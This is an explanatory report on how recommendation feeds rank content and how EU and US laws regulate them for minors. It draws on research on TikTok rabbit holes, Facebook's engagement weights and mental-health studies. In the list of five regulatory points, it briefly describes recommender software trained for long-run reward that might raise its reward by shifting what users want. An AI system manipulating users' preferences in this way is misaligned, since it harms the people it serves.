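# Regulating what recommendation algorithms may optimise for and how they may be used on minors

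## How a recommendation feed works and where a rule can act on it

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items a user sees, such as the videos on TikTok, the posts on Facebook and X, and the suggestions beside a YouTube video. Most large systems predict how each user will respond to each item and put the items with the best predicted response at the top. The companies that run these systems have mostly decided for themselves what counts as a good response, and they have usually chosen engagement, meaning measurable activity such as watch time, clicks, likes, comments and return visits. Legislators and regulators in the European Union and the United States now want a say in that choice, especially when the user is a minor (a person under 18, unless a particular law sets another age). Some of their rules limit the personal data a feed may use. Others concern what a feed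 may maximise, or features such as autoplay that prolong a session.

### From all posts to one screen

In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan pieced together the main steps of a recommendation feed from research papers, company statements and leaked documents, and concluded that the similarities between platforms far outweigh the differences. X's feed is the easiest to describe because the company has published large parts of its code since 2023. However, outsiders cannot confirm that X runs the code it published, as Bekavac and Mayer acknowledge in *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026).

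No platform can score every post in the time a feed takes to load, so a fast, rough search first gathers a shortlist. Narayanan estimates that the shortlist contains a few hundred items, while in the version of X that Bekavac and Mayer examined, it contained about 1,700 posts. Some come from accounts the user follows and the rest from strangers. X's software turns the user's history and every post into lists of numbers and picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters remove posts that are too old, that the user has already seen, or that come from people the user has blocked.

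Next, a machine-learning model estimates how likely the user is to take each of several actions on each shortlisted item. X (2026) lists fifteen such actions in the description accompanying its code, including liking a post, replying to it, lingering on it, reporting it and muting its author. The estimates are based on the assumption that people who behaved alike in the past will respond alike to similar posts, and on an enormous record of behaviour. Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years and skips half the videos leaves a record covering more than half a million videos. Age, gender and location help when a user has just joined, but they soon matter little because the model can pick up the same patterns from behaviour, even if nobody intended it to.

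Recommendation systems are still poor at predicting whether a user will engage with any single item. Users engage with less than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms, and with a little over 5% on TikTok. The systems do much better in the aggregate, at finding a video that will hold a large audience or finding the small audience that will like an obscure video.

The software then combines each item's predictions into a single score, sorts the items by score and makes some corrections. X lowers the scores of further posts by the same author, so that one account does not fill the feed, and adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow. A last filter removes deleted posts, spam and gore. X places advertisements between the remaining posts, and the top of this list appears on the screen.

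The user watches, swipes, likes or leaves, and the company records each response. The model uses this record to make its next predictions, and engineers use it to train the next version. But the company gathers responses only to items it chose to show, and people pay more attention to items at the top, so part of what looks like taste in the record is an effect of the earlier ranking.

### The score and its weights

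The usual way to combine the predictions is a weighted sum. With three predicted responses it is

score = w1·p1 + w2·p2 + w3·p3

where each p is the predicted probability of a response and each w is a number for how much that response counts. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, draw a distinction here that matters a great deal for regulation. The probabilities are forecasts, which can be right or wrong. The weights are a judgement by the platform about what each response is worth.

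Suppose a feed has three videos to rank for one teenager, and the model has predicted how likely she is to finish each one, to like it, and to say later that it was worth her time.

| Video | Finishes watching | Likes | Later says it was worth the time | Score with weights 1, 0.5, 0 | Score with weights 0, 0.5, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
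| C | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

When finishing has a weight of 1 and the later verdict has a weight of 0, A ranks first by a wide margin. If the company swaps those weights, B ranks first and A last, even though the videos, the teenager and the predictions are the same. A partial change can also change the order. If the company gradually moves weight from finishing to the later verdict, keeping their sum at 1, B overtakes A when the verdict's weight reaches about 0.39, and A falls to last place at about 0.67.

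Real formulas have more terms and much smaller probabilities. Li and Gao report that in the code X released in 2023, a reply counted 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. According to Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the ranking code X published in January 2026 apparently omitted the weights, so readers could see which responses counted but not how much. X released the weights in August. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, reports that a reply had dropped to 5, while copying a post's link to share it counted about 20 and following its author about 4. Blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights, which push a post down.

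Engineers set these numbers by hand and revise them by experiment. In an A/B test, the company shows a new version of the feed to a random group of users, keeps a control group on the old one, and compares the two, for instance by how many people open the app on a given day. The measure it uses is in effect a second objective, which can take priority over the one in the formula. Early in 2021 Facebook trained a model on survey answers to recognise posts that users considered bad for the world, so that it could demote them. According to Narayanan, the first version suppressed objectionable posts, but people opened the app less often, and Facebook deployed a weaker version. Short tests can also mislead. Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year, and companies run experiments that long only for a few important decisions.

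The weights also change often. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one user's commentary on X's public code, lists five values for the "not interested" weight between August and early December 2026, running from −43.2 to −55.72. Only the proportions between weights affect the order of posts, and the weight for a like seems to have risen too, from the 0.5 that Hutchinson gives for August to 0.708. If both readings are right, a predicted "not interested" cancelled about 86 predicted likes in August and about 79 in December, so the penalty weakened slightly relative to a like even though its own weight grew. A statute that capped or fixed a single weight would therefore be easy to satisfy and would have little control over the order of posts.

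The weights are also only part of the objective. Li and Gao simulated X's 2023 ranking using posts about the 2024 US election and looked for changes that would reduce the advantage of posts linking to unreliable sources. Changing the weights had little effect or increased that advantage. Adding a condition to the weighted sum worked better. The condition lowered a post's score unless the model predicted enough replies and quotations, and at the stricter settings it cut unreliable sources' share of exposure by about 8%. This result comes from a simulation, and the condition did not help against individual misleading claims, but it is still a reason for rules to define the objective as the entire method of turning predictions into a ranking.

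### Implicit and explicit signals

Finishing a video is an implicit signal, something the company infers from behaviour. Users give explicit signals when they state a preference on purpose, such as by choosing a topic, tapping "show me less" or saying after a video that it was worth the time.

Companies favour implicit signals mainly because there are so many of them. YouTube's researchers explained in 2016, in a passage that Narayanan quotes, that they trained their model on completed watches because these outnumbered thumbs-up and survey answers by orders of magnitude. Implicit signals also arrive immediately and for every item, whereas nobody can trace a user's satisfaction after six months back to one ranking decision. They are also closely tied to revenue, since more watching gives companies more attention to sell. Facebook took in $86 billion in 2020, nearly all of it from selling users'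 attention to advertisers, according to Hagey and Horwitz's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (2021).

The objection to implicit signals is that they capture users' reflexes better than their judgement. Narayanan imagines a TikTok user who swipes past a medical expert's reminder about flu shots and lingers on an angry video that he enjoys in the moment but later regrets. His viewing data would show a clear preference for the angry video.

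Explicit and implicit signals are hard to separate in practice. A like takes a deliberate tap, and YouTube's researchers classed the thumbs-up as explicit, yet likes are a standard component of engagement. Feeds that optimise for engagement already use some explicit signals. X, for example, applies a heavy penalty for "not interested". Few people answer surveys, so a company that wanted to rank by an explicit signal such as "worth the time" would have to predict everyone else's answers, most likely from implicit signals such as what they had watched.

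### Facebook's new weights and the Haugen disclosures

A change in how Facebook weighted posts did much to create the demand for rules on ranking. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", chiefly between friends and family, over passive viewing of professional content. He presented this as a sacrifice for users' well-being and expected them to spend less time on Facebook. Internal memos that Hagey and Horwitz reviewed for the *Wall Street Journal* show that the company had another motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and the company feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

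Under the new point system, a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a significant comment, message or reshare was worth 30, so an "angry" reaction counted five times as much as a like. Multipliers adjusted these values for how closely the two people were connected. Nieman Lab (2021) reports that a staff member had warned that favouring reactions could also favour spam and clickbait.

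The change partly succeeded by Facebook's own measures. Time on the platform fell, as the company had predicted. The decline in comments slowed, and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. But many users said in surveys that their feeds had become worse, and Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it drew comments and reshares. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative.

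Staff proposed remedies. In spring 2020, after early tests had shown less false content, Facebook weakened the part of the formula that favoured posts likely to be reshared in long chains, but only for civic and health posts. When a team asked to extend the change, Zuckerberg was open to a test, but the team leader wrote in a memo that "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact" (MSI is the interaction score). That year Facebook also cut the weight of a reshare from 30 to 1.5 and kept the weight of a comment high. Narayanan suspects that this backfired too, because divisive posts reliably get comments, though he adds that nobody outside the company can know.

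Many of these documents became public in 2021 through Frances Haugen, who had spent nearly two years on Facebook's civic integrity team and copied tens of thousands of pages before she left. Tech Brew's *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen points to 2018 algorithm overhaul as key problem* (2021) reported that she traced many of the company's problems to the 2018 overhaul. Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed. He has a point, because memos and the recollections of party staff cannot measure the feed's effect on a country's politics. They are better evidence about the company. Its researchers had linked a set of weights to bad results, its engineers had a partial remedy, and its chief executive would extend that remedy only if engagement did not suffer. To a legislator, that was enough to make ranking look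 like a decision for which someone could be held responsible.

### Why the rules single out minors

*Personalization and Youth Online* (Hales and Hawkins, 2026), a report for the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, gives two reasons for treating minors differently. Children and adolescents are still developing the ability to judge content, recognise manipulation and resist a sales pitch, and they may know little about what data a service collects about them. The usual defence of engagement, that people get what they choose, is therefore weaker for a thirteen-year-old. How much harm feeds do to young people is a separate and disputed question.

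Hales and Hawkins also argue that the same immaturity makes personalisation more useful to minors, since it can filter out unsuitable material and fit lessons to a pupil's level. Their best example compares two services that track behaviour in the same way. A learning platform records which lessons a child completes so it can pick the next exercise, while a social media platform records every scroll and pause so it can lengthen the visit. A ban on collecting behavioural data would apply to both. Rules for minors alone have another drawback, because a company can apply them only if it knows which of its users are minors.

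### Five points at which a rule can act

A rule can take hold of a feed at five places.

1. The data used: which facts about a user may enter the predictions.
2. The objective: which responses may count in the score, and in what way.
3. The system's ability to change the user: whether a company may train software for long-run reward, which the software may be able to raise by shifting what the user wants.
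4. The presentation: how items reach the screen, with or without autoplay, endless scrolling and notifications.
5. The resulting harm: what the company must prevent, by whatever means it prefers.

A rule that acts on only one of these places leaves the others unregulated. If a law forbids any use of the teenager's watch history, the company can still rank videos by how often people in general finish them, and video A may well stay first. If the law instead forbids giving weight to finishing, the company can still use her whole watch history to predict what she will call worth her time. Switching off autoplay gives her a moment to stop, but it changes neither the data nor the order of the videos. Training for long-run reward is harder to fit into the example, because the table holds her probabilities fixed and such a system might increase its reward by changing them. A duty to prevent harm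 covers all of these, but someone has to establish what the harm was and whether the feed caused it.

### Laws in force, proposals and preliminary findings

The texts that act on these points differ in legal standing. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is a law in force. As Bekavac and Mayer summarise it, platforms must disclose the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language. Services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce the risks they create, including risks to minors, and offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person.

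The European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, has issued guidelines on protecting minors under Article 28 of the Act. They recommend that platforms turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default for minors and rely more on explicit signals. The guidelines are not binding, as the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Europe Unveils New Evidence-Based Guidelines to Advance Safer Platform Design for Minors* notes, but they will influence how the Commission judges whether a platform complies.

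A proposed law, including a bill in the US Congress or a state legislature, binds nobody until it is enacted. The EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, becomes law only if the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agree on a text, and both can amend it. In the United States, a court can also suspend enforcement of a law that has already passed while a challenge to it is pending.

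A preliminary finding is a step in enforcing an existing law. The Commission tells a platform that it provisionally believes the platform has broken the DSA, and explains why. The platform may respond before the Commission takes any decision or imposes a fine, and it can challenge a final decision in the EU courts. Until then, the finding is evidence of how the Commission reads the law, and the breach remains an allegation.

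## What is known about the effects of feeds on young people

Legislators who want to restrict feeds for minors usually believe that feeds harm them. That belief can mean three things. Social media may harm young people whatever order the posts come in. Personalised ranking may harm them, so that the same apps would do less harm if they showed posts by date. Or the harm may come from ranking for engagement, in which case a feed could still use a teenager's data if it were optimised for something else.

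These claims support different laws. If social media itself causes the harm, a minimum age for accounts makes sense and a rule on ranking would achieve little. If personalised ranking causes it, legislators should limit the data a feed uses, and if the engagement objective causes it, they should require a different one. Testing the first claim requires comparing young people with and without social media, testing the second requires comparing ranked and unranked feeds, and testing the third requires comparing two ranked feeds that differ only in what they maximise.

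### Test accounts on TikTok and Instagram

The most alarming evidence comes from test accounts, which researchers run to imitate a user and record what a feed shows. Amnesty International's *Driven into the Darkness* (2023) used 40 automated TikTok accounts posing as 13-year-olds, half in the United States and half in Kenya. Each scrolled through the For You feed, TikTok's main stream of recommended videos, for just under an hour a day over ten days. The accounts never liked, searched for or followed anything. They watched a video twice if its description contained a word from a set list, and otherwise skipped it. Some accounts had a list of 150 words related to mental health, such as "sadtiktok" and "struggling", some had a list of 480 general words, such as "comedy", and some had both.

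Reviewers then classified 540 videos that TikTok had recommended to four of the accounts showing an interest in mental health. They judged 17% of the first day's videos potentially harmful, and 44% of the tenth day's. Feeds changed faster on three other accounts that a researcher operated by hand. After at most about 20 minutes, between 57% and 72% of the videos in each feed were about mental health struggles.

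"Potentially harmful" is a broad category. Of the 147 videos that reviewers put in it, 68 showed people talking about their own anxiety, depression or self-harm without romanticising it. Another 20, or about 4% of all the videos reviewed, glamorised or trivialised such suffering, mentioned plans for self-harm or suicide, or encouraged either. Amnesty is reasonably concerned about the accumulation of such videos, including ones that would be harmless or even helpful on their own. But a reader who takes the 44% to mean videos promoting suicide will badly overestimate how many of those the accounts were shown.

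Mental health videos made up less than 1.5% of the feeds of accounts with both lists, and Amnesty saw no "rabbit hole", its term for a feed that narrows to one subject. These accounts had three times as many general words as mental health words, so their signal of interest in mental health was much weaker. Another group switched halfway through to a shorter list of words associated with more extreme content. The share of mental health videos then fell in that group's American accounts, apparently because the feed contained few videos with those words. The automated test is therefore better evidence that a feed narrows than that it escalates to more extreme content.

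Amnesty International's *Dragged into the Rabbit Hole* (2025) found clearer signs of escalation in France in July and August 2025. A researcher ran three TikTok accounts registered to 13-year-olds, rewatching videos about sadness or mental health and skipping the rest. All three feeds showed sad videos within five minutes, before the researcher had signalled any preference. After 15 to 20 minutes, the feeds consisted almost entirely of videos about mental health, up to half of them sad or depressive. Two accounts received videos expressing suicidal thoughts within 45 minutes, and the third in under three hours. TikTok had told EU regulators that it takes measures against concentrated content on subjects such as sadness and hopelessness, but Amnesty saw no sign of these measures in the three feeds.

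To test whether this result would recur, the researchers copied portions of one account's viewing history onto new automated accounts and collected 201 recommendations for each, without giving TikTok any further signal. When rewatched sad or depressive videos made up 4.9% of the copied history, such videos made up almost 13% of the recommendations, and when they made up 7.6%, the share rose to 16%. Videos about self-harm and suicide produced a weaker response. The 4.9% figure understates the accounts' interest, because the history included videos on other subjects that the original account had skipped. Nearly everything that account chose to watch concerned sadness or mental health.

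In Northeastern University's *TikTok still delivering self-harm and suicidal content in France, Northeastern research finds*, a TikTok spokesperson responded that the researchers had designed the experiment "to reach a predetermined result", with no regard for how real people use the app, and that 95% of the content shown to the automated accounts had nothing to do with self-harm. The company also said it has more than 50 safety features for teenagers and removes nine in ten videos that break its rules before anyone sees them.

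The 95% figure excludes the sad and depressive videos, which were Amnesty's main finding, and the accounts operated by a person. TikTok's argument about how people use the app is stronger, because few teenagers skip everything except sad videos, and Amnesty's own accounts with mixed interests in 2023 had ordinary feeds. The tests describe what happens to a child who lingers on sad videos and little else. Such children may be uncommon, but the content is most dangerous for them. Northeastern University's researchers, who ran the automated part of the tests, said they did not know whether English-language feeds would behave the same way, since TikTok may moderate English more heavily.

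The Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide prevention charity, reported even higher figures in *Pervasive-by-design* (2025). Its researchers posed as a 15-year-old girl and spent several months collecting popular posts under hashtags associated with suicide, self-harm and depression, which signalled an interest in those subjects to the apps. In May and June 2025 they watched 300 consecutive recommended videos on Instagram and 342 on TikTok, and judged 97% and 96% of them, respectively, likely to be harmful, particularly in large amounts. When they used a new feature to request more videos like the harmful ones they were watching, the apps showed a message saying they would see more of the same for 30 days.

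These percentages come from deliberately steered feeds, and the foundation does not claim that a typical child with the same interests would see the same proportions. They are still good evidence that neither company had effectively limited how far someone could steer the feed of an account registered to a 15-year-old. TikTok and Meta, which owns Instagram, disputed the findings (Euronews, 2025).

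Test accounts cannot show how many real children have feeds like these. Molly Rose Foundation's *Children’s exposure to suicide, self-harm, depression and eating disorder content* (2025) surveyed children about what they had come across on six platforms. According to The Independent's *Half of girls exposed to harmful content online* (2025), the sample was nearly 2,000 and half of the girls had seen harmful posts within a single week. The posts counted as harmful ranged from those promoting eating disorders to those about feeling hopeless, so this figure too covers material of very different severity.

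In November 2026, the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok had failed to assess and reduce the risk of rabbit holes. TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate", according to an Amnesty researcher's commentary, *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* (Dittmer, 2026).

### From exposure to harm

Test accounts cannot show whether feeds harm young people, so evidence of harm must come from real users. The best-known case is that of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old British girl who died from an act of self-harm. At her inquest in 2022, the coroner found that online content had made a "more than minimal" contribution to her death. She had viewed about 16,000 Instagram posts in her last six months, and roughly 13% concerned suicide, depression or self-harm. A Meta representative told the inquest that the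 content was "nuanced and complicated" and that people with suicidal thoughts should be able to express them online. The coroner's finding is strong evidence about one death, but it cannot establish how often such content contributes to a death or whether a different ranking would have kept the content from her.

The Molly Rose Foundation cites a systematic review of research on self-harm content in general, in which harmful effects outweighed protective ones such as peer support. It accepts that researchers still need to establish how strong any causal link is. Its summary states, less carefully, that technology plays a role in 24% of suicides among people aged 10 to 19. The figure comes from Rodway and colleagues (2022), who recorded suicide-related internet use in that share of deaths. People may go online because they are already suicidal, so the figure does not show that the internet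 caused these deaths, let alone that a ranked feed did.

Interviews can suggest how a feed might make an illness worse. "Luis", a 21-year-old student in Manila with bipolar disorder, told Amnesty International that when he felt low, about 80% of his TikTok feed was about mental health. The sad videos kept coming after his mood had lifted, because the feed was still responding to what he had watched. Amnesty acknowledges that it is difficult to attribute anyone's mental health condition to a single factor.

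### Experiments that changed the ranking

In a randomised experiment, researchers assign people to different feeds by chance, so any later difference between large groups is probably due to the feed. The main experiments of this kind involved adults and were mostly about politics.

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest feed experiment, run in cooperation with Meta during the 2020 US election campaign. It compared consenting users whose ranked feeds were replaced with posts in reverse date order with users who kept the normal feed. The experiment included about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram and lasted three months. Those with chronological feeds spent much less time on both apps. They also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, though those on Facebook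 saw less uncivil content. Their political attitudes did not detectably change.

Showing posts by date reduced the time people spent on their feeds, which is one aim of laws against addictive feeds, but it also showed them more unreliable material. Hales and Hawkins similarly warn that feeds without personalisation may expose young people to more spam, abuse and misinformation, because a ranking system can push such posts down.

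*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that ranking has little political influence, which many people had concluded from the absence of an effect on attitudes. In the summer of 2023, without X's involvement, the researchers paid American users to use either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. About three quarters had been using the ranked feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching ranking on and of switching it off separately.

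| Outcome | Ranking switched on (1,206 users who began without it) | Ranking switched off (3,759 users who began with it) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Finds the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has a negative view of Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

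The numbers are percentage-point differences from users who kept their original feed. All the effects of switching ranking on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off are. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to the accounts people followed. The ranked feed promoted posts by conservative activists, and some users began following those activists and continued to do so after ranking was switched off. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, so it preserves part of the earlier ranking's effect.

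The study has three limitations. The users who began with a chronological feed had chosen it over X's default, so they may not respond to ranking as other people would. Among participants whose settings the researchers could observe, about 11% were not using the feed they had been assigned. The study tested X's ranking as it was in 2023, and the company has changed it many times since.

If the same asymmetry holds for teenagers, switching off the ranked feed of a 16-year-old who has used it for three years might do less than keeping a 13-year-old from starting to use one. Experiments that only switch ranking off would also understate the effects of ranking.

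In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues isolate the effect of the order of posts more closely. They used a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts up or down in people's existing X feeds, which changed how people felt about the opposing party. Together, these studies leave little doubt that ranking can change what adults see, how long they stay and, in some conditions, what they think.

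There is much less evidence on well-being. Gauthier and colleagues also asked participants about their life satisfaction and found no significant effect. But the participants were adults who used a largely text-based platform for seven weeks. Their results are a poor guide to how years of watching short videos affect 13-year-olds, so they don't establish whether personalised ranking harms minors.

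### The dispute over adolescent mental health

Researchers have studied social media as a whole for longer than they have studied feeds, and they still disagree about its effects. The debate starts from a rise in depression, anxiety and self-harm among adolescents in several countries. In England, for example, one in five women aged 16 to 24 reported self-harm in 2014, three times the share in 2000, according to research cited by the Molly Rose Foundation. Ranked feeds did not exist until well after 2000.

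The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt makes the best-known argument for a large causal effect in *The Anxious Generation* (2024). He holds that smartphones and social media transformed childhood between about 2010 and 2015, and that this is a major cause of the rise in mental illness. He cites the timing, similar trends in several countries and the larger increase among girls, who use social media more heavily. He also argues that studies of individuals miss much of the damage. A girl who quits Instagram on her own may feel no better because she loses touch with friends who still use it, although her class might benefit if everyone quit together.

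The psychologist Candice Odgers replied in a review for *Nature* (2024) that the research does not support this account. She argued that most studies find small associations or none, and that where heavy use and poor mental health occur together, the mental health problems may come first, because young people who are already struggling use social media more or use it differently. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski's *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019) analysed three large surveys covering more than 350,000 adolescents and found that use of digital technology accounted for at most 0.4% of the differences in well-being. Haidt and the psychologist Jean Twenge object that this figure combines social media with television and games, and that the association is stronger for girls who use social media heavily.

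Correlations cannot show whether social media use worsens mental health or poor mental health leads to more use, so studies that come closer to an experiment deserve more weight. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared students' mental health as Facebook opened to American colleges one after another from 2004. Students' mental health worsened after Facebook reached their college by about 0.085 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 47th. This is some of the best evidence that social media can harm young people, but the harm is hard to attribute to ranking because Facebook had finished most of this expansion before it introduced the News Feed in September 2006.

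In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave one of the two apps for the six weeks before the 2020 US election. Compared with people who left for only one week, those who gave up Facebook improved by 0.06 standard deviations on a combined measure of happiness, depression and anxiety, and those who gave up Instagram improved by 0.04. The Instagram improvement seemed to come mainly from women under 25, the group in the study closest to teenage girls, though this result was exploratory. The participants were adults, and the weeks before a bitter election may not be typical.

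Average effects of this size are compatible with the accounts of bereaved parents. If social media lowered well-being by a full standard deviation for one teenager in twenty and had no effect on the rest, the harm to that one teenager would be severe, but the average effect would be only 0.05 standard deviations. A trivial effect on everyone could produce the same average, so researchers cannot tell from the average alone whether social media seriously harms a minority.

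Official bodies have read this research differently. In May 2023 the US Surgeon General called for urgent action, citing a "growing body of research about potential harms", in an advisory that Amnesty International quotes. That December, *Social Media and Adolescent Health*, a report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, concluded that the research did not show social media changing adolescents' health across the whole population. The two bodies disagree less about the data than about who should bear the burden of proof. The Surgeon General thought the possible harm serious enough to act on before researchers had settled the matter.

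Social media probably does some harm to some young people, but current evidence gives much less support to the claim that it is the main cause of the decline in adolescent mental health.

### Whether the engagement objective is to blame

The claim that legislators most need to justify a rule on objectives, that optimising for engagement itself harms young people, has the least direct support. Comparing ranked and chronological feeds cannot test this claim, because switching between them changes several things at once. The chronological feed stops predicting engagement, but it also stops using most of the personal data and, on X, drops posts from accounts the user does not follow. If people fare better, any of these changes might be the reason. A proper test would keep the same users, data and stock of posts, change only the weights in the ranking score, and follow the users' health long enough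 to see a difference.

Companies are well placed to run such tests. Facebook came close to doing so when it demoted posts that users were likely to consider bad for the world. Visits fell, which supports the view that improving the quality of a feed can reduce engagement. But the test measured only posts and visits, so it doesn't show whether teenagers became less depressed.

The test accounts offer indirect support. In both Amnesty studies, rewatching alone was enough to fill a feed with sad videos, so a system that treats watch time as a sign of interest will show more of them to a user in a low mood who lingers on them. A different objective might avoid this. But the Molly Rose Foundation's researchers also explicitly asked the apps for more harmful videos, and the apps confirmed that they would be shown more. A feed ranked by stated preferences could therefore give the same material to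 a depressed teenager who asked for it. Changing the objective may reduce the problem, but some content would still need a limit that neither viewing habits nor requests could override.

### What young people gain and what they ask for

Any restriction also does some harm if feeds benefit young people. American teenagers use TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat largely for fun and connection, according to Pew Research Center's *Teens’ Experiences on TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat* (2026). A ban on personalisation would still let them see their friends' posts, but would make it harder for them to find strangers who share their interests.

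Hales and Hawkins describe the young people who might lose most if feeds were restricted. A teenager in a rural area who writes science fiction games may have no one nearby to share them with, and a recommendation system can bring his work to other young developers. Someone who is afraid to ask a parent about her identity or health may find reliable information through a personalised service. A teenager who is hard of hearing can receive captioned videos without searching for them each time. These scenarios are plausible, but Hales and Hawkins do not measure how often feeds help in these ways. They also cite research in which teaching software that adapts to a pupil's level generally improves results. This is good evidence for adaptive teaching, but it only weakly supports the benefits of video feeds, which have a different purpose.

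The same recommendation can help one viewer and harm another. A video in which someone describes living with depression may make one viewer feel less alone and another feel worse. Amnesty's reviewers counted such videos as potentially harmful, while Hales and Hawkins count peer support among the benefits of personalisation. A filter that removed every post about depression would protect the second viewer but deprive the first of that support.

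Young people's own views are similarly mixed. In spring 2026 the European Commission consulted children on its planned consumer law, the Digital Fairness Act. *Findings from the consultation with children on The Digital Fairness Act* (Janta, Copping and colleagues, 2026) analyses answers from 4,786 children aged 12 to 17. The children chose to take part, and more than 70% came from Germany or Romania, so the results do not represent young Europeans as a whole.

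Of the features the consultation covered, the children were most positive about apps and algorithms deciding what they see next. About 32% liked this, 26% disliked it and 25% did not mind. They were most negative about endless scrolling, which 37% disliked, followed by notifications at 36%. On autoplay, 38% said they did not mind it. The question was introduced with a statement that these features can make it harder to stop and may keep people online longer than they planned. This probably encouraged negative answers, which makes the relative popularity of algorithmic selection more notable.

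A feature that children like can still harm them, and some children may not have known what they were judging. In a poll of 1,000 people aged 13 to 25 that Amnesty International commissioned in France in late 2024, almost half of respondents, and 64% of those aged 13 to 15, did not know that platforms choose content using their personal data and interests. The poll also suggests that users struggle to protect themselves, since 69% had tried to avoid toxic content but only one in five said they had succeeded.

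In the Commission's consultation, 48% of the children wanted some form of control over features that hold their attention: 5% wanted to ban them all for minors, 23% wanted to ban some of them, and 20% wanted them off by default unless parents approved switching them on. About 28% wanted to keep the features as they are (35% of boys and 22% of girls), and Janta and colleagues report that a fifth of the children were unsure.

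## Rules on the personal data a feed may use

Amnesty's test accounts received narrow feeds because TikTok kept a record of what they rewatched. The simplest legal response is to forbid feeds from using such a record when the viewer is a minor. The company may still rank posts for engagement, but it may not use what that minor has watched, liked or lingered on. California and New York have passed laws on this model. The EU's milder rule requires the largest platforms to offer everyone a choice of feed.

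### California's definition of an addictive feed

California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976) became law in September 2024. Its key term is "addictive feed", and Public.Law's *Health and Safety Code section 27000.5* reproduces the definition. A feed is addictive if it displays several pieces of media that users have made or shared, and the operator recommends, selects or prioritises them based, "in whole or in part", on information that the user has provided or that is otherwise associated with the user or their device.

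Whether a feed counts as "addictive" under the law depends on its use of stored data about the user, not on whether it is habit-forming. The state does not have to show that the feed made anyone watch longer, that the company meant it to, or that a child came to harm. A feed that shows everyone the same videos is not covered, however gripping they are, but one that uses a child's history to select dull videos is. One stored fact about the user is enough, however little it counts in the score. The media must also come from users, so a streaming service that recommends only films it has licensed falls outside the definition.

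The Act then makes seven exceptions. Four of them concern the information a company may use:

- information that the company does not keep attached to the user or device, and that does not concern her earlier interactions with other people's posts;
- search terms, if the company does not keep them attached to her either;
- her privacy and accessibility settings, technical facts about her device, and signals showing whether she is a minor;
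- her express request to see, block, raise or lower a particular item or a particular author's posts, provided that no other data about her affects the choice and that audio and video do not start by themselves.

The other three cover private messages, the next item in an existing series from the same source (again without autoplay), and any selection the company has to make to comply with the Act.

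A teenager may therefore follow a skateboarder and see everything he posts. She may also search for skateboarding and get results, but the company is not allowed to use that search to put skateboarding videos in her feed the next day. The text does not seem to let her choose skateboarding as a standing topic either, since the exception for requests covers only items and authors. This is odd because a chosen topic is an explicit signal, and the European Commission's guidelines recommend that feeds rely more on such signals. A like does not count as a request because it only expresses approval of a video.

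Read literally, the definition might even rule out the ordinary filter that removes posts a user has already seen, because that filter uses her earlier interactions. A separate clause protects good-faith steps to restrict access to media and might cover the filter.

### Parental consent and the one-hour default

The Act, whose full text appears in Legalfina's *Section § 27000*, bans companies from giving a minor an addictive feed without "verifiable parental consent". Until the end of 2026, the ban applies only if the company actually knows that the user is under 18. From 1 January 2027, it applies unless the company has reasonably determined that the user is an adult, so companies must treat users of unknown age as minors.

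Even when a parent consents, the company must by default limit the child to one hour of the addictive feed a day, and only the verified parent can change the limit. Evergreen Economics' *Economic Impact Analysis of Proposed Regulations* (2026), written for California's Attorney General, estimates that the state's minors each spend 994 hours a year on the main platforms and assumes that 80% of this, or 795 hours, goes to personalised feeds. The default limit would allow 365 hours a year, less than half of that 795. Parents can also set the app to open on a feed that uses no information about the child except her age, but as Evergreen Economics points out, the Act does not turn this setting on by default. A parent who consents keeps the right to sue if the feed damages the child's mental health.

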